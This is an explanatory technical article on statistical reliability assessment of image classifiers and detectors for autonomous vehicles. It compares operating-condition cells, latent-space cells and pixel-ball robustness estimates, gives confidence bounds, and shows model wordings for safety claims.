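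The classifier may start to fail somewhere other than at these limits. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance therefore also fit a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the conditions, to the results of simulated drives. The tree splits visibility at 2,615 and 4,828 metres, both inside the mildest fog class. An assessor should check such rules before using them. If the tree uses the same units as the table, one rule excludes fast driving in heavy rain only when visibility is above 2,615 metres, which makes little sense.

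### Estimating how often combinations occur

Multiplying the frequencies of separate conditions can give a very wrong frequency for their combination if the conditions are not independent. Suppose there is fog 2% of the time, and dawn and dusk make up 8% of the time. If the two were independent, there would be fog at dawn or dusk 0.16% of the time. But if half of all fog occurs at dawn or dusk, the combination occurs 1% of the time, about six times as often. *CUBICS* multiplies beliefs about separate conditions, so an assessor should check the results against counts of the combinations themselves.

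Wiesbrock proposes including such dependencies through a probabilistically extended ontology, which avoids filling in a huge table by hand. *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (2024) had introduced the idea. The modeller draws a tree of the things that can occur in the ODD and their properties, then gives the frequency of each value, such as the shares of different types of railway line and the shares of gentle and sharp curves. The modeller also states how the properties are related, for example that high-speed lines tend to have gentler curves. A program then calculates the probability of each combination.

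Many different tables of combinations have the same totals for each property, so the result depends on the kind of relation the modeller chose. Wiesbrock suggests testing these relations against recorded data where possible.

The finished model can generate test cases in realistic proportions. Wiesbrock contrasts this with combinatorial testing, which chooses combinations for coverage and ignores how often they occur. He reports that even rough frequency models gave better estimates in earlier experiments. In a railway research project, his group used a basic model to generate simulated test scenes for an object detector. He says the next step is a thorough trial on a concrete AI system.

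An assessor can also use the model to reweight existing tests. In Wiesbrock's dog-and-cat example, the two testers measured accuracies of 94% and 86%. If they weight their results for dogs and cats by the animals' real frequencies, both should get about 90.7%, the accuracy in use.

Reweighting cannot make up for missing pictures, though. The first tester had only 100 pictures of dogs, but dogs make up three sevenths of the animals in use. The 95% margin of error is about 3.1 percentage points, compared with 1.8 for 1,000 pictures in the right proportions. The skewed set therefore gives about the same precision as a representative set a third its size.

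### Sharing evidence when the condition is uncertain

*CUBICS* counts successes r and failures s in each situation, its name for a combination of conditions. It turns these into three numbers that add up to 1:

belief = r/(r + s + 2), disbelief = s/(r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2).

The estimated success rate is the belief plus half of the uncertainty. With no evidence, the uncertainty is 1 and the estimate is 50%. This is the same as starting with a prior under which every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely.

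Sometimes the vehicle's situation is uncertain. If its sensors give an 80% chance of rain, *CUBICS* adds 0.8 of each success or failure to the rainy count and 0.2 to the dry count.

This mixes the two failure rates. Suppose half of all pictures are rainy, and the classifier fails on 20% of rainy pictures and 1% of dry ones. If the sensors always give the true condition a probability of 80%, the estimated failure rates will approach

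rain: 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 16.2%
dry: 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 4.8%.

More data reduces the uncertainty but doesn't correct these estimates. Their average is still right, at 10.5%. But if the vehicle moves to a place where 90% of pictures are rainy, the weighted sum gives 15.1%, while the true failure rate is 18.1%.

If the assessor knows how often the sensors confuse the two conditions, they can solve the two equations above for the true rates and get 20% and 1% again. This works only if the confusion is unrelated to the classifier's failures. But light rain, for example, might be both easier to mistake for dry weather and easier for the classifier to handle.

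In the *CUBICS* simulation, the estimates approached the true rates in all eight situations and remained least certain in the rare ones. However, the simulation always revealed the true situation, so it did not test the sharing rule.

### A pedestrian detector in different weather

*CUBICS* also tests YOLOv12, a network that finds objects in pictures and draws boxes around them. The pictures come from BDD100K, a set of 100,000 driving pictures with labels for conditions such as the weather. The network was trained on one part of the set, and the evaluation used another 10,000 pictures. For each person in these pictures, the detector either found the person or missed them:

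| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimated share found | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pictures | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.0053 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

The pooled rate of 65.3% hides a serious weakness in fog. If the 22 people in fog at dawn or dusk are treated as independent, the 95% range for the share found is about 8% to 45%, well below the pooled rate even at its upper end. But they may appear in only a few pictures, and people in the same picture are not independent. *CUBICS* suggests restricting use in such conditions or collecting more data there.

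Weather explains few of the misses, however. The detector misses 35% of people even on clear days, and the 17 people it missed in fog at dawn or dusk are 0.2% of all misses. Finding all 17 would raise the pooled detection rate by less than 0.1 percentage points. Distance and obstruction probably matter more, so an assessor who wants cells with clearly different failure rates should also divide people by their size in the image and how much of them is visible.

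*CUBICS* combines the situations into one overall estimate of 65.3%, the same as the pooled count. The two must match when the weights come from the same pictures, because every exact partition gives the same total. The cells become useful when the conditions in operation differ from those in the data.

The combined estimate has 21 times the uncertainty of the pooled one, and *CUBICS* concludes that the pooled estimate can be overconfident. Much of this difference may come from the formula, which adds 2 to the counts for each situation. Splitting the data into k situations therefore multiplies the average uncertainty by about k. Five kinds of weather and three times of day would give a factor of about 15, even if the detector performed equally well in all 15 combinations. The pooled estimate is overconfident only if someone applies it to a different mix of conditions from the one in the data.

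### Wrong labels and scarce data

To test the effect of wrong labels, *CUBICS* moved up to half of the clear-day evidence into snowy nights or into fog at dawn or dusk. Snowy nights had plenty of data, so their estimate changed only moderately. The estimate for fog was much more sensitive.

Under the formula above, moving 1% of the clear-day evidence into the foggy cell adds about 28 people found and 15 missed. The estimated share found there rises from 25% to 51%, and the uncertainty falls from 0.083 to 0.030 because the cell appears to have more data. *CUBICS* reports that uncertainty rises with wrong labels, but its formula gives the opposite result. An assessor therefore cannot rely on the uncertainty to reveal wrong labels. A person should check the condition labels in rare cells, which takes little time because these cells contain few pictures.

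Only one truck appeared in fog at night, and the detector missed it. A simple success rate would be 0%. *CUBICS* gives 33% because its prior pulls the estimate towards 50%, and it reports an uncertainty of 0.67. Neither percentage is a reliable measure of how well the detector finds trucks in fog, but the assessor can see from the high uncertainty that there is almost no evidence.

The choice of prior also matters in small cells. In fog at dawn or dusk, changing the prior success rate from 10% to 90% raises the estimated share of people found from 21.7% to 28.3%. On clear days, the same change shifts the estimate by only 0.04 percentage points.

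### How finely to divide the conditions

Under Wiesbrock's uniformity hypothesis, the assessor should keep dividing the cells until the failure rate is likely to be equal across the samples in each one. In practice, this means stopping when no other recordable factor separates the failures from the successes.

For example, suppose the classifier fails on 6 of 300 night pictures from lit streets and 21 of 300 from unlit roads. If the true rates were equal, a difference this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, so the assessor should split the cell. If the counts were 12 and 15, there would be no clear reason to split it.

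Wiesbrock concedes that nobody can do this systematically with realistic resources, and recommends making the model as detailed as possible. But more detail leaves fewer pictures in each cell, and an assessor who tries dozens of factors will find some differences by chance. It is better to use one set of pictures to choose the cells and another to estimate their failure rates.

A cell that mixes easy and hard pictures biases the total only if its pictures are not a random sample of those seen in operation. This can happen when testers collect most of their night pictures in the city centre, or when a simulator generates lit streets and unlit roads equally often.

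### The cost of testing every combination

As with samples from a norm ball, an assessor needs about 3,000 independent pictures without a failure to be 95% confident that a cell's failure rate is below 0.001. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, so testing each one to this standard would take about 3.07 million labelled pictures. Being 95% confident in all 1,024 bounds together would take about 10 million. If a combination occurs in only 1 of 100,000 pictures, the vehicle would have to take about 300 million pictures to collect 3,000 examples.

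Good classifiers also often fail a test that allows no failures. A classifier with a true failure rate of 0.0005, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 pictures without an error. Wiesbrock gives a formula for a test that allows some failures. For a limit p₀ and an expected rate p, it requires

n ≥ (z₁√(p(1 − p)) + z₂√(p₀(1 − p₀)))² / (p − p₀)²,

where z₁ and z₂ depend on the accepted risks of rejecting a good classifier and accepting a bad one. If both risks are 5%, z₁ and z₂ are 1.645. With a limit of 0.001 and an expected rate of 0.0005, the test needs about 31,500 pictures, more than ten times as many as the test without failures.

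The maker also has to fix the classifier's settings before the test. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) warns that choosing a classifier's operating point after the test can make the result too optimistic. For a sign detector, the operating point could be the score above which it reports a sign.

### A bound on the weighted total

Estimating the weighted sum takes far fewer pictures, because a cell that is rare in operation cannot add much to the sum. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016) derive this result in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* for systems such as the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor.

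Suppose the assessor runs nᵢ tests in cell i and sees no failures anywhere. If the true failure rates are λᵢ, the chance of this result is at most e^(−Σnᵢλᵢ). At 95% confidence, the assessor can rule out any set of rates that makes this chance less than 5%. The remaining sets all satisfy

Σ nᵢλᵢ ≤ ln(1/0.05) = 3.0.

We want the largest total failure rate, Σ Pᵢλᵢ, that this limit allows. Raising λᵢ adds to the total in proportion to Pᵢ and uses up the limit in proportion to nᵢ. The worst case therefore puts all the failures in the cell with the largest ratio of Pᵢ to nᵢ, which gives

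λ ≤ 3.0 × max(Pᵢ/nᵢ).

If the assessor divides N tests among the cells in proportion to their probabilities, every ratio is 1/N and the bound is 3.0/N. About 3,000 tests then give a bound of 0.001, whether there are 5 cells or 1,024. Ordinary testing on random pictures from operation gives the same bound without any cells.

The cells matter if the operational profile might change. Bishop and Povyakalo give an example with 3,000 tests in five classes. The rarest class has a probability of 0.002 and gets 6 tests. If that probability turns out to be 0.102, the bound rises from 0.001 to 0.051, though an exact calculation gives 0.040. Adding 300 tests to the rare class lowers the bound to 0.0022, and adding 300 to every class returns it to 0.001.

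Extra tests for rare cells can add little to the total number of tests if the cells' probabilities remain small. For 50 very rare classes, Bishop and Povyakalo suggest a minimum of 5 tests each. This adds at most 250 tests to the 4,600 needed to show a failure rate below 0.001 with 99% confidence.

An assessor who knows very little about the profile can still set a limit on each cell's probability. Suppose none of the 1,024 combinations will make up more than 1% of inputs. Then 30 failure-free pictures in each cell give a bound of 3.0 × 0.01/30 = 0.001 on the total. This takes 30,720 pictures, about a hundredth of the number needed to test every cell separately, and the bound holds for any profile within that limit.

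However, a bound on the total gives little assurance about any particular cell. If 1,024 cells are equally common, 3,000 pictures give about three per cell. A cell with no failures in three pictures could still have a failure rate of up to 63%, at 95% confidence.

Wiesbrock shows why this can be unacceptable. Suppose a train may miss at most 1 in 100 million people on the track. If it misses 1 in 10 billion people with light skin and 1 in 50 million with dark skin, and the two groups are equally common, it meets the requirement on average, but people with dark skin face 200 times the risk. The requirement should therefore apply to each group separately, with separate tests for each. An assessor should decide in advance which conditions need their own limit. Testing ten such conditions, each with a limit of 0.001, would take about 30,000 pictures in total, before allowing for the chance that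 one of the bounds is false.

### Dependent pictures

All of these sample sizes assume independent tests, but failures often come in clusters. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, explain that the inputs that make a system fail tend to lie close together, and a system that meets one may stay among them for a while. For example, a self-driving car that suddenly enters difficult conditions can make a series of mistakes.

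If m pictures come from each drive past a sign, and the outcomes within a drive have an average correlation of ρ, then n pictures are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Suppose the vehicle's maker has 3,000 pictures from 100 drives, with 30 pictures per drive. If the correlation is 0.5, these are worth about 194 independent pictures, so a test without failures gives a bound of about 1.5% instead of 0.1%. If all pictures from a drive succeed or fail together, only 100 independent tests remain and the bound is 3%.

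The assessor cannot detect this correlation from a test without failures, but can avoid the problem by using one random picture from each drive. Counting each drive as one test also works, but it gives a failure rate per drive rather than per picture. The drives also need to differ. If all 100 go past the same sign, the results provide little evidence about other signs.

Salako and Zhao allow for an assessor's doubts about independence. They consider every prior that fits the assessor's stated beliefs and report the lowest confidence any of them gives. In some cases, this gives less confidence after a long run without failures than after a run with a few. One possible reason is that failures spread through a run suggest that failures don't cluster, while a run without any may have ended before a cluster appeared. They also find that if an assessor starts with too little confidence in the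 system, further successful tests can eventually reduce that confidence.

*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) similarly derives conservative bounds for the case where no test fails, using the assessor's stated confidence that the tests are positively or negatively correlated.

### Conditions that nobody recorded

A dirty lens could make the classifier fail in any weather, but the results will not show this if the log has no entry for it. The failure rates remain correct as long as the same share of test and operational pictures is taken through a dirty lens. If testers clean the camera every morning and customers do not, the estimated failure rate will be too low in every cell. *CUBICS* acknowledges that its overall estimate does not account for conditions that nobody has met or thought of.

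An assessor can look for such factors by comparing the same cell across vehicles, places and months. If the failure rate for rainy nights differs clearly between two vehicles, an unlogged factor probably affects the classifier. The comparison cannot reveal a factor that is constant across the test data, such as a camera model that every vehicle uses.

The recorded conditions can also be used to detect when the vehicle leaves its operational design domain (ODD). Christensen and colleagues place a smooth bump around each recorded combination of values, such as speed, altitude and visibility. They combine the bumps into a score between 0 and 1, and count a new combination as inside the ODD if its score is above a threshold. They set the threshold with held-out data to limit how often it excludes valid conditions.

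An assessor could put everything that scores below the threshold into the remainder cell and assume that the classifier fails there. This handles unusual values of recorded conditions but cannot detect unrecorded conditions. The score also does not reflect how often each combination occurred, so the assessor still has to calculate the cell weights from counts.

Failure rates can also change over time, as lenses age or the maker updates the network. *CUBICS* gives old and new evidence the same weight, so thousands of old successes can hide a recent rise in failures. The assessor should restart the counts after each network update unless there is a good argument that the old results still apply.

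### Standards and guidance

The functional safety standard IEC 61508 sets conditions for statistical testing that apply directly to cells. According to Bishop and Povyakalo's summary, tests of systems that act only on demand must follow the same distribution as operation, be independent, and reliably detect failures. There must be more than 100 tests, with no failures. A test set with equal numbers of pictures for each type of weather does not meet the first condition, but Bishop and Povyakalo's bound can be used to correct for the difference.

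For road vehicles, ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended function, including hazards that arise when nothing is broken. *CUBICS* describes how engineers in this area look for the conditions that trigger these hazards and build tests around them. The rare weather cells in a failure estimate can supply candidate conditions. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles more specifically.

In its concept paper guiding the development of machine-learning applications, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) requires developers to define an ODD for the machine-learning component itself and use it to manage their data. According to *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (2025), EASA specifies certain properties of the ODD but gives no guidance on its format or how to create it. An applicant therefore has to justify the choice of conditions and the number of divisions.

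EASA proposed more detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported a three-month consultation and said EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation.

Covering the ODD does not show that a classifier is stable under small changes to its input. A classifier could label 3,000 different rainy pictures correctly and still change its answer when a few pixel values in one of them change slightly. If a safety case must show stability as well as a low failure rate, the assessor also needs tests or proofs that cover small changes to individual pictures.

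## Combining the representations in one failure estimate

An assessor can count how often a condition or a region of latent space occurs in operation, but cannot do this for each of 10⁴¹⁰ pixel cells. However, small changes to a single picture are easiest to describe in pixels. The image experiments of Zhao and colleagues and Dong and colleagues therefore use both spaces, taking the weights from a variational autoencoder (VAE) and the failure rates from pixel balls.

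The encoder compresses each picture to a code of 8 numbers for MNIST or 16 for CIFAR-10. Kernel density estimation, also used for the two-dimensional points, then estimates how common each region of codes is. For the failure rates, a program randomly changes each pixel value in a picture by up to a fixed limit and estimates how often the classifier mislabels the result.

A VAE can make the operational profile easier to learn, but Zhao and colleagues write that such methods "cannot reduce the number of cells to be evaluated", because robustness is defined in pixel space. Each latent cell corresponds to a vast number of pixel cells, and the assessor can test only a few of them.

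### Two versions of the method

Zhao and colleagues divided the latent space into cells and evaluated the most probable ones, 170,000 for MNIST and 23,000 for CIFAR-10. They took each cell's failure rate to be the average failure rate of the pixel-space norm balls around images sampled from it. At the reported 0.43 and 6.74 seconds per cell, the evaluation would take 20 hours for MNIST and 43 for CIFAR-10 on one machine.

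Even 170,000 cells probably hold very little of the profile. If the MNIST codes follow the standard normal distribution that a VAE is trained towards, their density in 8 dimensions is highest at zero, where it is (2π)⁻⁴, or 0.00064. A cell with a side of 0.1 has a volume of 10⁻⁸, so 170,000 cells hold at most about a millionth of the probability. If the reported size of 0.1 is half the side, they hold at most 0.03%. Real codes form clusters, which raises these figures, but it is very unlikely to raise them to the 99% that Zhao and colleagues suggest as a target. Zhao and colleagues also suggest assuming a failure rate of 1 for the remaining cells, which would bring the total close to 1. The published estimates are therefore probably averages over the evaluated cells alone.

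Dong and colleagues dropped the latent cells. They gave each collected picture a weight w, the estimated density at its code. They then decoded the code into a clean picture, placed a pixel ball around it, and drew k of these balls at random. Their estimate is

λ = Σ wᵢλᵢ / Σ wᵢ, summed over the k balls.

They also calculated a confidence bound from the variation between balls, which the earlier image experiments lacked. The two versions gave these estimates:

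| Data set | Training | Test error | Zhao and colleagues | Dong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 0.0235 | 0.0365 | 0.00047 |
| MNIST | On attacked pictures | 0.0212 | Not tested | 0.00018 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 0.0853 | 0.2344 | 0.3152 |
| CIFAR-10 | On attacked pictures | 0.1628 | Not tested | 0.0968 |

The ordinary MNIST classifier has the same training and test errors in both papers, so it is probably the same network. Yet one estimate of its failure rate is 77 times the other.

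### Poor robustness or unrealistic noise

Zhao and colleagues attribute the gap between test error and estimated failure rate to poor robustness. Their image classifiers often fail on images with added noise, so the estimated failure rates are higher than the test errors.

But they also assume that their data are a random sample from operation, and they point out that ordinary accuracy testing then already estimates the failure rate. With 10,000 test pictures, the 95% range for the CIFAR-10 test error is about 8.0% to 9.1%, far below the estimate of 23.4%. For MNIST, the range is 2.1% to 2.7%, and the estimate is 3.7%.

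The two figures cannot both be right for the same profile. If the pictures seen in operation are like those in the test set, the test error is the better estimate, because the test pictures already contain any camera noise. If pictures in operation are as noisy as those in the pixel balls, the test set does not represent operation, and the assumption behind the weights is false.

The noise in the balls is also strong. Dong and colleagues used a radius of 0.1 for CIFAR-10, and uniform noise between −0.1 and 0.1 has a standard deviation of 0.058, or about 15 brightness levels out of 255. That is nearly six times the sensor noise of 0.01 in the earlier example. A CIFAR-10 classifier that fails under such noise has a real weakness, but it adds to the failure rate only if the camera is that noisy.

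An assessor can measure the noise by photographing the same sign many times in quick succession from a fixed position. The differences between the photographs show how large the noise is and whether neighbouring pixels change together. After adding this noise to clean simulated pictures, the assessor can use them to estimate a failure rate that is relevant to operation.

In another experiment, Dong and colleagues tested CORONET, a decision tree with 11 inputs that helps doctors decide whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19. Its estimated failure rate rose as they increased the radius, which allowed larger random changes to the inputs. The true failure rate cannot depend on the radius, because the patients stay the same. The estimate agreed with one from 100,000 plain random samples, but this checks the calculation, not whether the changes are realistic.

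### Counting common pictures twice

Dong and colleagues' estimate for MNIST is about 50 times lower than the test error. A likely cause is that their formula counts the operational profile twice. If the collected pictures are a random sample from operation, common kinds of picture already appear more often among the balls, and weighting each ball by density favours them again. Unrealistic noise cannot explain the low estimate.

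Suppose two regions of the latent space have the same volume. Of 1,000 operational pictures, 800 fall in one region, where the failure rate is 0.01, and 200 fall in the other, where it is 0.10. The true failure rate is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.028, and a plain average over balls around the 1,000 pictures gives the same answer. With density weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the estimate becomes

(800 × 0.8 × 0.01 + 200 × 0.2 × 0.10) / (800 × 0.8 + 200 × 0.2) = 0.015.

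Density weights would be correct if the assessor had spread the balls evenly over the latent space. If the balls are centred on a random sample of operational pictures, the assessor should use the plain average. Dong and colleagues also calculate this average for comparison, and report that it is much higher than the weighted estimate on MNIST and worse than the test error.

Training pictures may also have lowered the estimate, because the classifier makes fewer mistakes on them. Dong and colleagues probably included some, since they drew 70,000 balls and MNIST has only 10,000 test pictures. But even the combined error on all 70,000 MNIST pictures would be about 0.8%, 16 times the estimate. The balls also surround VAE reconstructions, which may have lowered the estimate further if the VAE turned unusual digits into more typical ones that are easier to recognise.

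The CIFAR-10 results show that such an estimate can mislead someone choosing between two classifiers. Training on attacked pictures cut the estimated failure rate from 31.5% to 9.7% but nearly doubled the test error, from 8.5% to 16.3%. If the vehicle's pictures resemble the test set, an assessor who relied on the estimate would choose the classifier that makes more mistakes.

### The underwater vehicle

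Dong and colleagues also applied the method to a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects equipment and then returns to a docking cage. Its detector, the neural network YOLOv3, must recognise six kinds of object, including pipes, gas tanks and the cage. The colour pictures are 256 by 256 pixels, the codes have 8 numbers, and the pixel balls have a radius of 0.06. The profile was fairly flat, so weighting made little difference to the result.

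As with CIFAR-10, training on attacked pictures lowered the estimated failure rate but made the detector worse on ordinary test pictures. Its average precision, a score lowered by missed objects and false alarms, dropped from 0.92 to 0.85 over all six objects. For the docking cage, which the vehicle has to find at the end of every mission, it dropped from 0.91 to 0.71.

The balls probably contain almost none of the pictures that the vehicle takes. The VAE's reconstruction error on test pictures was 0.003. If this is a mean squared error on values from 0 to 1, a typical pixel value is off by 0.055. A picture lies inside the ball around its reconstruction only if none of its 196,608 values is off by more than 0.06, and Dong and colleagues note that the VAE blurs the background. Dong and colleagues also left out pictures with more than one labelled object, so an assessor would have to estimate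 the failure rate on those separately.

On the wheeled robot, training on attacked pictures reduced average precision much more, from 0.99 to 0.80, and to 0.52 for one-way signs. The estimated failure rate also worsened, so it can reflect a large loss of accuracy even though it did not reflect smaller ones.

### Nesting the cells

Instead of taking weights from one space and failure rates from another, an assessor can place one kind of cell inside another. Operating conditions form the outer cells, because a log or a sensor can identify them. Each condition contains ranges of latent codes or of measured factors such as distance and viewing angle. The innermost level describes the small changes that remain when all of these are fixed, mainly sensor noise. The failure rate is then

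λ = Σ P(c) Σ P(j | c) λ(c, j),

where c runs over the conditions, j runs over the ranges within a condition, and λ(c, j) is the failure rate over all pictures and noise in that inner cell.

The assessor has to estimate P(j | c) separately for each condition. If the vehicle drives more slowly at night, for instance, it may take more pictures of each sign from close up. The noise can differ too, since cameras usually produce noisier pictures in the dark. A single ball radius would be too large for day or too small for night.

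Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Distribution-Aware Testing of Deep Learning*, describe the two inner levels. They write the distribution of pictures as

p(x) = ∫ p(x | z) p(z) dz,

where p(z) says how common a latent code is and p(x | z) describes the pixel changes around the picture that belongs to it. We can read this as a recipe for making a picture: draw a code, decode it, then add noise. The balls may overlap, because the formula describes how pictures arise and does not assign each one to a single cell. But it gives the right failure rate only if real pictures arise in roughly this way.

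They aim to find errors, not to estimate how often errors occur. They rank the test pictures by the density of their codes multiplied by a measure of how vulnerable the classifier appears there. A genetic algorithm then repeatedly recombines noisy copies of the top-ranked pictures. It first favours mislabelled copies and, once most are mislabelled, also favours those that look most like the original. The search stays within the r-separation distance, so it relies on the same assumption about labels as Zhao and colleagues' cells. Reweighting cannot turn its results into a failure rate, because pictures ranked below the cut-off have no chance of being selected.

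### Recent work on the inner level

*Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) reviews ways to estimate how often small random changes alter a classifier's output. Of the 15 methods it compares, 12 add pixel noise and only two use changes such as rotation. Those two are the most useful for nested cells, because an assessor can sample rotations or shifts according to how often they were recorded.

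The review classifies the two reliability papers under total statistical robustness, which is the average, over operational inputs, of the chance that a random change leaves the output the same. This measures robustness rather than astuteness, so an assessor has to compare each output with the correct label instead of the original output, as Zhao and colleagues did. According to the review, there is still no rigorous general method for using robustness results to support claims about a whole system.

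*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) applies a similar two-level structure to language models, with image classifiers as a comparison. The operational profile gives the frequency of each kind of task, and a second distribution describes the forms in which people present that task. Zhao warns that the assessor must not count variation as a separate risk if the profile and a representative sample already include it. He also says that a small pixel distance alone does not show that two inputs are the same task, which is more cautious than the 2021 assumption that every small ball has a single label. The article proposes a research programme, and nobody has yet validated the complete method.

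To avoid counting sensor noise twice in nested cells, the assessor should not add noise if λ(c, j) comes from camera pictures taken in operation, because those pictures already include it. If λ(c, j) comes from clean generated pictures, the assessor has to add realistic noise before running the classifier.

### A worked assessment

Suppose the delivery vehicle's maker divides operation into four conditions and tests the sign classifier on 10,000 independent pictures. All the figures are invented.

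| Condition | Probability | Errors / pictures | Failure rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry day | 0.70 | 10 / 5,000 | 0.002 | 0.0014 |
| Rainy day | 0.15 | 20 / 2,000 | 0.01 | 0.0015 |
| Dry night | 0.12 | 40 / 2,000 | 0.02 | 0.0024 |
| Rainy night | 0.03 | 100 / 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.0030 |
| All | 1.00 | 170 / 10,000 | | 0.0083 |

The estimated failure rate is 0.83%. The raw error rate of 170 in 10,000, or 1.7%, is about twice as high because the maker tested difficult conditions more often than they occur.

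The assessor calculates the variance of the estimate by adding up P²λ(1 − λ)/n over the four conditions, where n is the number of test pictures. This comes to 5.3 × 10⁻⁷, so the standard deviation is 0.00073. The 95% upper bound is therefore 0.0083 + 1.645 × 0.00073 = 0.0095. If the probabilities come from 10,000 independent unlabelled pictures, their uncertainty hardly changes this bound.

A change in the profile affects the estimate more. If rainy nights double to 6% of inputs and dry days fall by three percentage points, the estimate rises to 0.0112, well above the bound.

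The assessor can now split the worst cell by distance to the sign. Suppose two thirds of rainy-night pictures show signs nearer than 15 metres, and the classifier fails on 4% of these and 22% of the rest. The two groups contribute 0.02 × 0.04 = 0.0008 and 0.01 × 0.22 = 0.0022, which add up to the same 0.0030. Distant signs on rainy nights make up 1% of inputs but about a quarter of all failures, so the maker might require the vehicle to slow down in the rain at night until it is close enough to read the signs.

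For evidence about small changes, the assessor draws another 400 pictures at random from operation. For each picture, a verifier tries to prove that the classifier gives the correct label however the pixels change, as long as none changes by more than one brightness level, or 1/255. It succeeds for 320 pictures, or 80%. Of the other 80, the classifier mislabels 3 before any change, and the verifier finds a counterexample for 7 and runs out of time on 70.

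The radius is small because a verifier may be unable to prove larger balls free of failures. Dong and colleagues tried a verifier on one ball for each of their four MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers, with radii of 0.3 and 0.1, and could not prove any of the balls failure-free. For three of them, the failure rate estimated by sampling was below 10⁻¹⁸. An assessor who counted unproved balls as failures would assign these three a failure rate of 1.

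### Why the two results should not be multiplied

Zhao et al. and Dong et al. both summarise their approach as "reliability = generalisability × robustness". They intend this as a rough idea, and their calculations average failure rates instead. An assessor who took the formula literally might multiply the 99.17% of pictures labelled correctly by the 80% of pictures with a proof and get 79.3%. That implies a failure rate of 20.7%, which is 25 times the measured rate.

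Most of the missing proofs are time-outs, which are not failures. If a faster verifier proved those 70 balls too, the proved share would rise to 97.5% and the failure rate implied by the product would fall to 3.3%, even though the classifier and the pictures had not changed.

A perfect verifier would not solve the problem. If the radius of the balls shrinks to zero, each ball contains only its own centre, and the proved share is the share of pictures labelled correctly, 99.17%. The product is then 0.9917² = 0.9835. This implies a failure rate of 1.65%, which counts nearly every mistake twice.

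Multiplication does have a place when the test pictures lack noise. Suppose the 0.83% came from clean simulated pictures. Realistic noise makes the classifier fail on 0.1% of those it labelled correctly, and by luck corrects 5% of its mistakes. The share of noisy pictures labelled correctly is then

0.9917 × 0.999 + 0.0083 × 0.05 = 0.9911,

so the failure rate is 0.89%. Here 0.999 is the probability that a correct label survives noise that occurs in operation. The share of proved balls tells us something else, namely how often a verifier can rule out every possible change of a given size.

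The proofs are still useful as separate evidence. If the verifier proves 90% of the balls from dry days but only 30% of those from rainy nights, the assessor has a reason to test rainy nights more heavily. The proofs can also support a claim about stability, if the safety case needs one.

Statistical methods can take into account evidence gathered before operational testing. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) expresses such evidence as beliefs about a classifier's rates of false alarms and missed detections. Like Salako and Zhao's method, it then reports the worst result that any prior consistent with these beliefs can give. To use proofs in this way, the assessor would have to argue what an 80% proved share implies about the failure rate, because no formula gives this.

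### Matching cells to the requirements

No single kind of cell meets all six requirements for a weighted failure estimate:

| Requirement | Pixel balls | Latent cells | Continuous factors | Operating conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cover all inputs without overlap | Cubes can, but there are far too many | Only for pictures the generator can make | Yes, if the ranges are absolute values, not changes to one photograph | Yes, with a remainder cell |
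| Known correct label | Below the distance at which labels change | If the generator takes the label as input, or after people check | Within ranges that people have checked | No, each picture needs its own label |
| Probability of the cell | Not practical for images | Count encoded pictures | Count measured values | Count log entries |
| Failure rate | Proof for small balls, otherwise samples | Proof for generated pictures, samples for real ones | Proof for calculated pictures, samples for real ones | Samples only |
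| Realistic variation | Sensor noise at best | As good as the generator | The chosen factors only | Everything the camera meets, if the sample is representative |
| Assign a new input | Distance calculation | Encoder | Measurement or pose estimate | Log, sensor or person |

Operating conditions are the best choice for the outer cells because they can cover everything and their probabilities are easy to count.

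### Wording the claims

A claim should name the version of the classifier, the inputs it covers, what counts as one input, what counts as a failure, and the confidence. Dong and colleagues suggest counting one input per object, the first frame in which the object is large enough to classify, so that successive inputs are closer to independent. For a sign, this is usually the most distant view, so the failure rate in later frames may be lower.

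With the invented figures above, and assuming that the test pictures are such first frames, the maker could write:

| Evidence | Model wording |
|---|---|
| Pixel balls | "For at least 76% of operational pictures, at 95% confidence, version 3 gives the correct label to every picture within 1/255 of each pixel value." |
| Latent cells | "Version 3 outputs 'stop' for every picture that generator 2 makes from the listed codes. It made no errors on 300 labelled camera pictures with codes in these cells, so its failure rate there is below 1% at 95% confidence." |
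| Continuous factors | "For at least 93% of daylight photographs of signs, at 95% confidence, version 3 keeps the correct label at every calculated rotation up to 5 degrees either way." |
| One operating condition | "On rainy nights, version 3 mislabels at most 12% of signs in the first frame, at 95% confidence." |
| Weighted total | "Version 3 mislabels at most 1.1% of signs in the first frame, at 95% confidence, provided that rainy nights make up no more than 4% of inputs and the other conditions keep their recorded proportions." |

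The wording for pixel balls depends on the assumption that a change of one brightness level never alters the correct label, which is easy to accept for such a small change. At a radius of 0.3, the maker would have to replace "the correct label" with "the same label".

The last claim allows 1.1% rather than the calculated 0.95% to leave room for a small increase in rainy nights. Zhao's 2026 article recommends stating such limits in the claim, along with the changes that require a new assessment. A new version of the network invalidates all five claims. If only the mix of weather changes, the maker can keep the failure rate for rainy nights and recalculate the total with new weights. But the shares for pixel balls and rotations come from random samples of the old mix, so the maker has to reweight those samples or draw new ones.
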